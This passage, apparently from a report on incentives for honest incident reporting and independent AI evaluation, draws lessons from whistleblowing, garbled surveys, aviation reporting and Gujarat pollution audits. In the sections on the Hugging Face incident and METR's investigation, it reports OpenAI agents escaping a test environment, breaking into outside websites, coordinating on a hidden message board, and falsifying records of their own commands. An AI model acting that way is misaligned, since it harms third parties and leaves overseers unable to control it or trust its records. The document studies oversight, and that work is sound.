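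An authority that responds too predictably to complaints can therefore stop receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the response less predictable, for instance by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. The offender must then either punish a witness who kept quiet as he demanded, which takes effort and gives her little reason to obey again, or let people see that his threat was empty.

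Suppose speaking up about a fault gives a tester satisfaction worth £900, and an inquiry into it would be worth another £1,000 to her. Her team lead has threatened to punish her if an inquiry opens, which would cost her £2,000. If inquiries follow every report and nothing else, reporting leaves her £100 worse off, so she says nothing. Now suppose the company also opens inquiries into 20% of the teams that report nothing. She might be punished even if she stays quiet, and her report raises the chance of an inquiry by only 80 percentage points. Her gain from reporting is

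$$900 + 0.8 \times (1{,}000 - 2{,}000) = 100$$

so she reports the fault.

The extra inquiries have to be bearable for people who did nothing wrong. This is easier for AI developers than for most employers, who can't dismiss one manager in five at random. A developer can run unannounced tests on a random fifth of its systems without accusing anyone, and the tests may reveal faults that everyone had missed.

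Waiting for several complaints before acting can make those complaints less informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) studies witnesses who fear retaliation from someone who may have committed several offences. If the authority adds up the accusations to decide on a severe punishment, the reports can become almost uninformative. One reason is that a witness to one offence has less reason to expect that other people saw another. This mechanism may be weaker for faults in an AI system, because no one chooses who sees them, as an offender can with offences. But a manager could produce a similar effect by keeping testers from sharing what they find.

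### Adding false reports on purpose

A company can also create the unpredictability by randomly changing some of the answers it records, which is called garbling. Suppose it asks 50 staff whether they have seen an agent delete its own logs, and 10 say yes. The software records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2. About 8 of the 40 "no" answers are therefore recorded as "yes", and the company sees about 18 reports.

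If *r* people really report the fault, the expected number of recorded reports is

$$R = r + 0.2(50 - r) = 10 + 0.8r$$

so the company can estimate *r* by subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.8. With 18 recorded reports, (18 − 10)/0.8 gives 10.

A manager who gets hold of the list sees 18 names, but 8 of those people reported nothing. The list protects a lone reporter even better, because about 11 names would appear if only one person had reported the fault.

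This protection makes the count less precise. In this example, the estimate is typically off by about three people because the number of false reports varies by chance. The company can reduce the error to about 1.4, and still use the same formula, by choosing exactly ten people in advance and recording them as reporters whatever they say.

Garbling protects people less if the company repeats the question and keeps individual records. With fresh random changes each month, someone who never reports anything has a 1 in 15,625 chance of appearing on the list six months in a row. A manager who saw a name in all six months could be almost sure the person had reported something at least once. The company should therefore keep only the totals.

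Garbling adds the noise in software, so it doesn't rely on frightened people to obey a coin toss, as randomised response does. Staff still have to trust that the software works as promised. Garbling also suits only questions with simple answers. A red-teamer who has discovered a new kind of attack has to describe it, and her description may identify her.

### Harassment reports in garment factories

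In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked each whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a randomly chosen group, the system recorded two of every ten answers as "yes" regardless of what the worker said. The interviewers explained this beforehand and promised that a worker who said yes would not be the only one on record.

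| Harassment by a supervisor | Workers who said they had used the factory's own channels | Reported when asked directly | Estimated from garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The two figures for sexual harassment look inconsistent because the first column covers everyone interviewers asked directly, while the second covers only the group that got the standard survey.

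After adjusting for differences between groups, Boudreau and colleagues found that garbling raised reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. Each increase was between 4 and 5 percentage points. The percentages for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because few workers reported either when asked directly. Chatting with workers about family and hobbies to build trust had no significant effect overall, and neither did not asking which team they worked in or who supervised them.

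Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have responded to reassurance rather than to the garbling itself, because the interviewers also told them that the system made it safe to report a problem. They also assume that nobody made a false accusation. If some workers did, the estimates are too high. The method also depends on careful staff. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that interviewer's surveys.

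Of the teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did. The survey reached only about 40% of a typical team, so some of these workers probably had colleagues who were also harassed but not interviewed. Even so, a rule that required two complaints could miss many cases. It could also miss an AI fault that only one tester is in a position to see.

A single garbled complaint is weak evidence. If 5.7% of workers really report physical harassment, more than three-quarters of the recorded complaints will be false. The manufacturer could use the totals to decide that all supervisors need training, but not to dismiss a particular supervisor. An AI company could likewise use a garbled survey to decide where to test, then use the test results to decide whether to release the system.

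### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting system. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report errors and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt.

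The receipt protects a pilot from a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns from another source that she broke a rule, though the FAA can still put the violation on her record. She must have filed the report within ten days, the violation must have been accidental, and she must have had no others in the past five years. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.

An AI reporting system could copy aviation's neutral recipient for reports and its limited immunity. The immunity would help an engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. It would do less for a red-teamer who reports her employer's product, since she has broken no rule and fears her manager rather than a regulator. Hiding who filed a report would also be harder than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies build the most advanced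 AI models. A description of an unreleased model could point to a single team.

### Silence as a condition of leaving

A company can still deter criticism from people it can no longer fire. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The agreement also stopped people from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

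The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harsher language.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat reprinted it in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

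OpenAI said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline can hide a caller's identity from her colleagues, but the company still decides what happens to her complaint. Soviet whistleblowers had a similar problem when party investigators sent their letters back to local officials. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for details of its whistleblower protections so they could judge whether the government needed to step in.

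### Outside testers who could lose their accounts

Outside red-teamers have no job at the company to lose, but they usually need an account to test its system, and the company can ban them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could produce near-copies of film stills. A ban does more harm to testers who also depend on their accounts for other work.

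In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these testers. They would also promise not to close testers' accounts for this research, or at least give them a fair way to appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't reserve access for friendly researchers.

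Criminals could pretend to be researchers to avoid being banned. A company could ask testers to register first, but then it would know who they were before they found anything. If it let them stay anonymous and reversed mistaken bans on appeal, an honest tester might lose her account for weeks. Either arrangement is probably better than leaving testers to guess what will get them banned, because they may then avoid subjects such as weapons and hacking, where an undiscovered fault could do the most harm.

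### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. This leaves a gap for AI, because a company can build a dangerous system without breaking the law.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US federal law | Government employees, and private-sector staff in some circumstances | For private-sector staff, particular kinds of wrongdoing | In force |
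| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | People who work on AI | Violations of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | A proposal before Congress in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Violations of SB 53, or a serious danger that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
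| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | Violations of the EU's AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

Some of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand that the environment might not contain them. They campaign for stronger protection, so they aren't neutral about the bills, but the gap they describe follows from the wording of the existing laws.

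SB 53 might protect her if containing agents was part of her job and she could reasonably foresee a catastrophe. The law covers reports to certain managers, California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists or outside safety groups. It probably wouldn't protect paid raters who work for a contractor. In June 2026 two senators proposed adding protections like those in the federal bill to the annual defence bill, and their version would also cover contractors.

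Even under a well-written law, employers and whistleblowers can dispute the motive for a dismissal. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, not for raising concerns. She denies the discrimination. SB 53 and the EU directive make such cases easier to bring, because once a whistleblower has made an initial case, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. But the whistleblower may still spend years without their old job while a court decides.

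### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and the dispute over their dismissal is largely about contact with outsiders. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

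OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It later denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it didn't identify the information.

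The researchers believe they acted within the scope of their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. Forlini reports her saying that she had been given access to the account for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Wang said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch also reports that Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing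 them.

Later in October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

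Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove its case. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. Otherwise, it would have less reason to give outside evaluators access.

OpenAI employees whose job includes answering METR's questions may now answer fewer of them or ask a lawyer to approve each reply. The company could clarify the limits without disclosing personnel records by stating which messaging apps staff may use with evaluators, what they may share and who can approve exceptions. Nobody has published data on whether the dismissals have made staff more cautious, as the researchers warned they would.

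### Who disclosed OpenAI's incidents first

Representative Casar's office says in a letter to OpenAI that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. Koch, in an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, says OpenAI disclosed its part only after that. OpenAI and METR published longer accounts on 26 August, as Casar's office notes in a later letter.

Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website, and Reuters reported it on 4 September. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter that the researchers' findings suggest OpenAI knew by June, and asked why it had not disclosed the incident. Reports that agents had breached an Australian Medicare site and US government websites followed on 23 and 25 September. The Medicare breach had also happened in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia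 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company hadn't been as fast as it would have liked. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Late detection or long investigations, rather than secrecy, may explain some of the delay. Still, anyone who judged OpenAI's agents by the public record at the start of July would have missed the German and Australian cases.

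Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced its own break-in and outsiders found the German case. But outsiders can usually discover only incidents that affect them, so if an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company, the public will probably hear about it only from the company or its staff.

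Constantin reports on a letter from 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times for the claim that two employees warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face incident. The employees said OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also say OpenAI left these warnings out when it answered an earlier letter from Congress. If this account is right, nobody who relied on the company's public statements could have known about the warnings.

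Other employees have taken their doubts to journalists. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources, some of whom wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also feared that leaders would put profit before safety.

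Two dozen sources can't show how common these doubts are, because people with the strongest worries have the most reason to talk to a journalist. Their anonymity also doesn't prove that they were hiding their views at work. Neither company had released the models, so some managers may have shared their doubts. A garbled survey at each company would better estimate how many staff have them.

### Reading a low incident count

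A team that reports two incidents in a month may have had only two, or it may have had forty and reported 5% of them. An organiser can't tell which from the count alone, so they have to estimate what share of incidents staff report.

A company can estimate how many faults go unreported by planting harmless ones, after warning staff that some tests will contain them. Suppose it plants 20 and staff report 5, or 25%. If they also report 12 real faults, the true number of real faults is probably around 48. With only 20 planted faults, though, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 140.

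Planted faults can also help show whether staff are overlooking faults or are afraid to report them. The company could plant 20 faults that would embarrass a senior manager and 20 equally noticeable ones that wouldn't. If staff reported 18 of the non-embarrassing faults but only 6 of the embarrassing ones, they probably noticed most of the other 14 too but kept quiet.

Comparing staff reports with automatic logs gives another estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose the logs record 30 incidents, staff report 20, and 6 appear in both. Staff therefore reported a fifth of the logged incidents. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 incidents in total. But frightened staff may report mainly incidents they know the logs have caught, since they can't hide those. In that case, the true total is higher than 100.

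Other evidence can help an organiser who can't run these tests.

| What to look at | More consistent with safety | More consistent with silence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and serious incidents | Staff report many near misses and few serious incidents | Serious incidents come to light with hardly any near misses before them |
| Who raises the alarm | The company's own staff | Victims, journalists or outside researchers |
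| Confidential survey | Staff describe about as many incidents as they reported | Staff describe many more |
| A new, safer reporting channel | The number of reports barely changes | The number jumps, although the system hasn't changed |
| People who reported faults last year | They still report faults and their careers are progressing | They have stopped reporting, moved teams or left |

None of these signs is conclusive. Victims may be the first to report an incident because the company's monitoring is poor, and people change teams for many reasons. An organiser should be especially wary of a low count if managers earn bonuses for keeping it low. It would be safer to reward managers for how quickly they investigate and fix the problems their staff report, so that they have less to lose when someone finds a fault.

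## Appointing and paying outside evaluators

A developer can't dismiss outside evaluators as it can its own staff, but it may decide whether to hire them, give them data and let them publish. The best evidence on how such dependence affects reports comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who appointed and paid the auditors and then checked the auditors' figures.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

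From 1996, Gujarat required factories that were likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The regulator, the auditors and the factories still all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

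Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. About half of the factories carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered a proper audit and left a small profit.
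- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

The engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, much as Soviet managers reported just meeting their plans. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

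The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors at those factories still put far more particle readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

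About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders. It rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the improvement shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

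The researchers introduced the four changes as a package and had too few factories to test them separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Repeating auditors' readings may have helped too. Auditors became more accurate at factories under the old rules if engineers had recently repeated their readings at one of those factories. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms that earned it at some factories still reported less pollution at others.

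The changes probably also depended on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe an auditor no matter who assigned him. Even with some checks, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose them. A government that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't expect false reports to fall by 80%.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers often pay them for it. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. The difference between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by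 investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

Neither study assigned agencies at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring agencies to charge for ratings up front. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the borrower can still hire a different agency next time.

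### What AI evaluators need from developers

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR doesn't take it and relies mainly on donations, including support from the UK government's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free use of developers' models, which can be worth a lot. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but a field that relies on donations may stay too small to examine every important system.

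Evaluators need access as well as money. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Evaluators can test these without asking permission, but they can't see how the developer trained them or how its own staff use them.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. In 2025 OpenAI was about to release its model gpt-oss-120b for download, and METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious person could retrain the model to become dangerous. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine.

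METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account of the review. OpenAI asked it to remove one passage, which compared a confidential draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. METR wrote that the removal didn't change its conclusions. But the passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly followed, to set clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had thresholds, but it didn't share them. Readers of the review therefore couldn't tell how close the model came to those thresholds, whereas anyone in Gujarat could compare a reading with the legal limit.

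### METR's account of its own compromises

METR secured better terms for its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The four participating companies had no right to approve the report, though they saw a draft a week early and METR made minor edits in response. Even so, METR's wish to maintain good relations with them influenced some redactions and claims. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though these would be useful to a customer choosing between them. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it left out some interesting details without saying so. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

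METR deserves at least as much trust as an evaluator that has the same relationships but doesn't disclose them. If readers penalize METR for disclosing these relationships, other evaluators will learn not to disclose their own.

OpenAI set tighter limits that summer, when it asked METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

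The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, so they had six days and about 1,300 transcripts in total. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. Citing intellectual property, it also limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

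METR wrote that it was aware during the investigation that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. The adviser in Morris's model withholds warnings for a similar reason. METR may have been right to protect future investigations, but its report on this incident is slightly milder as a result.

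METR also relied on one of the models it was investigating. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but couldn't rule that out. OpenAI supplied the model free, as part of roughly $400,000 of credits. Repeating part of the search with another developer's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with a competitor's system.

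### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
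| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

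Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what they prevent readers from judging for themselves. It can also describe the conditions and limits of its work, and it considers this essential to the agreement.

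A stricter rule covers conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a safety monitor for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If the logs are unclear, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

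The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from engineers' honest mistakes. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what somebody has said, and if only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI may soon guess who said it. After the dismissal of the three safety researchers, OpenAI's engineers might reasonably say less. Apollo could reduce the danger by looking for documents first and by asking OpenAI to confirm many statements at once, including some Apollo had already proved.

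Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but agrees with other critics that it falls short of the promised employee-level access. METR, for instance, can investigate whatever it likes within one training run but could not investigate a problem in another. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another offer like that has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

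### Are these evaluators independent?

Critics can argue that OpenAI's outside evaluators aren't independent, because OpenAI chose them, limited what they could examine and holds the data. An evaluator can't do the work without access, whereas OpenAI could carry on without the evaluation. A reader made a similar point in a comment below METR's summary of its May report.

Selection can skew the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten qualified evaluators differ in how seriously they take the same faults, and a developer invites the four who worry least. Each report would match its author's private judgement, but together they would make the system look safer than reports from four evaluators chosen at random. Developers have a reason to prefer reassuring evaluators. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), one stated aim of outside testing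 is to build trust in the company's own evaluations.

Evaluators reply that they would otherwise know much less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show an evaluator whether the company's monitoring works, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

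METR's investigation supports this argument. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These findings are unfavorable to OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't have made them without records that only OpenAI could supply.

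Some supporters also see voluntary access as preparation for law. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* treats METR's May pilot as a model for what Congress should require, including regular access to internal models and no right for companies to approve the final report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedded evaluation a good first step, but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Lawmakers could learn from voluntary access which records evaluators need. They could also conclude that no law is necessary, or copy restrictions that a developer wrote for its own convenience. American air-crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to start work, and lawmakers could give AI investigators similar powers.

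In the meantime, a fault reported by an embedded evaluator is stronger evidence than the absence of a report. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. An evaluator free of pressure would find and publish such a fault 80% of the time, and one that depends on the developer would do so 40% of the time. Neither would ever report a fault that wasn't there. If either one publishes a fault, the reader can be sure it exists. If the evaluator reports nothing, the chance of a fault drops to 17% when the evaluator is free of pressure, but only to 38% when it depends on the developer.

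### Changing who pays and who chooses

Developers could all pay into a fund that hires evaluators, as a central pool paid Gujarat's auditors. No developer could then withhold payment because it disliked a report. The fund would also need to cover computing time, or evaluators would still rely on developers' free credits. Its fees would have to be high enough for evaluators to do the work properly. Gujarat's cheap audits were bad partly because the price didn't cover the measurements, and an evaluator with money for only a week's work on an AI system may also have to guess. Pooling the money would still leave open who chooses the evaluators and what they are allowed to see.

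Choosing evaluators at random removes the incentive to write lenient reports to win repeat business. Suppose each contract earns an evaluator £300,000 in profit, and a harsh report lowers its chance of getting the next one from 80% to 30%. An honest but harsh report then costs it £150,000 on average. If an outside body instead draws one of five qualified evaluators by lot, each has a 20% chance of the next contract, however harsh its last report was.

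Random choice suits AI less well than pollution audits because AI evaluators have different specialties. An expert on the inner workings of models can't simply replace an expert on cyberattacks, so the body would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of work, and some lists might contain only one or two names. The body would also have to deny the developer any say over who stays on the lists. New evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

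Someone should also repeat part of the work. Without random assignment, a soft report is worth £150,000 to the evaluator, so if the chance of a re-check is one in five, being caught would have to cost the evaluator more than £750,000 to outweigh that gain. Random assignment removes most of the incentive to write a soft report, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

For AI, a second team could rerun a random sample of tests if the developer kept the same version of the model and the evaluator kept its instructions and logs. The results wouldn't match exactly, because models often answer the same question differently, but the comparison would show whether the original results consistently favoured the developer. Nobody has published a comparison like this for AI evaluations, so we don't know how much evaluators' dependence on developers affects them. The Gujarat experiment can't be repeated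 for AI because it needed hundreds of factories, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

### Rights to publish and records of redactions

A right to publish protects an evaluator only if the developer can't get around it. OpenAI's promise not to seek redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable will be hard to enforce, since most embarrassing facts about an unreleased model are also confidential. OpenAI's protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, which would protect evaluators more if someone employed by neither side made the final decision and the report appeared on a fixed date even if the dispute was unresolved.

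Disclosing redactions is a small burden for a developer. METR opens its reports with a statement on whether the company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. This is useful, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of what is important. METR could also publish the number of redactions, the subject of each and the reason the company gave. Better still, an outsider with no stake in the result could read the private and public versions and say whether the public one gives a fair picture.

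### Assurance levels and official registers

Two evaluators can both report that they found no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Labelling each report with an assurance level, based on what its author could check, would show the difference. An evaluator at a low level might have tested only the public product, while one at a high level might have examined the model's internal workings, training records and monitoring. But an embedded team could have excellent access and little freedom to publish, so a single label for thoroughness could make a restricted report look more trustworthy than it is. Separate grades for access and independence would be better.

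California's 2026 laws regulate the organisations themselves, through rules on verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. Registration can keep out unqualified firms and let the state remove dishonest ones. Gujarat's experience suggests that this won't be enough, because its auditors already needed certificates and could lose them for false reports. A developer that can choose its own auditor can still look for the most lenient one on the register. The threat of losing a certificate is stronger when someone regularly repeats the auditors' tests, because the state can then find out which auditors deserve to lose theirs.

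### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, and a law could give it the right to enter their offices and inspect their records. Developers could also trust it with secrets they wouldn't share with a small non-profit. But politicians control its budget and choose its leaders. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following year, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the centre was getting a new director, Chris Fall.

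Both changes show that an institute's priorities can shift with the government, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding. Political pressure could make reports either milder or more severe. Ministers who want their country's companies to beat foreign rivals may prefer mild reports on those companies and severe ones on the rivals. A government in a dispute with one developer might want that developer to fail. Giving directors fixed terms and publishing the test methods before the results would help. Institutes in different countries could also test the same model, since they are less likely to face the same political pressure.

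Private evaluators may face some of this pressure too. An evaluator that replaces developers' money with government grants depends on the government instead, so having several funders is safer than having a single generous one.

### Reading an evaluation report

Anyone deciding how far to trust an evaluation can look for answers to these questions:

- Who chose the evaluator, and could the developer decline to invite it again?
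- Who paid, including in free credits, travel and equipment? Could the amount or the next contract depend on the findings?
- Who chose the questions and the dates? A report on one training run or one week in July can't tell readers much about the others.
- Did the evaluator choose its own data, or did the developer select it? If the developer did, look for a check that the selection was complete.
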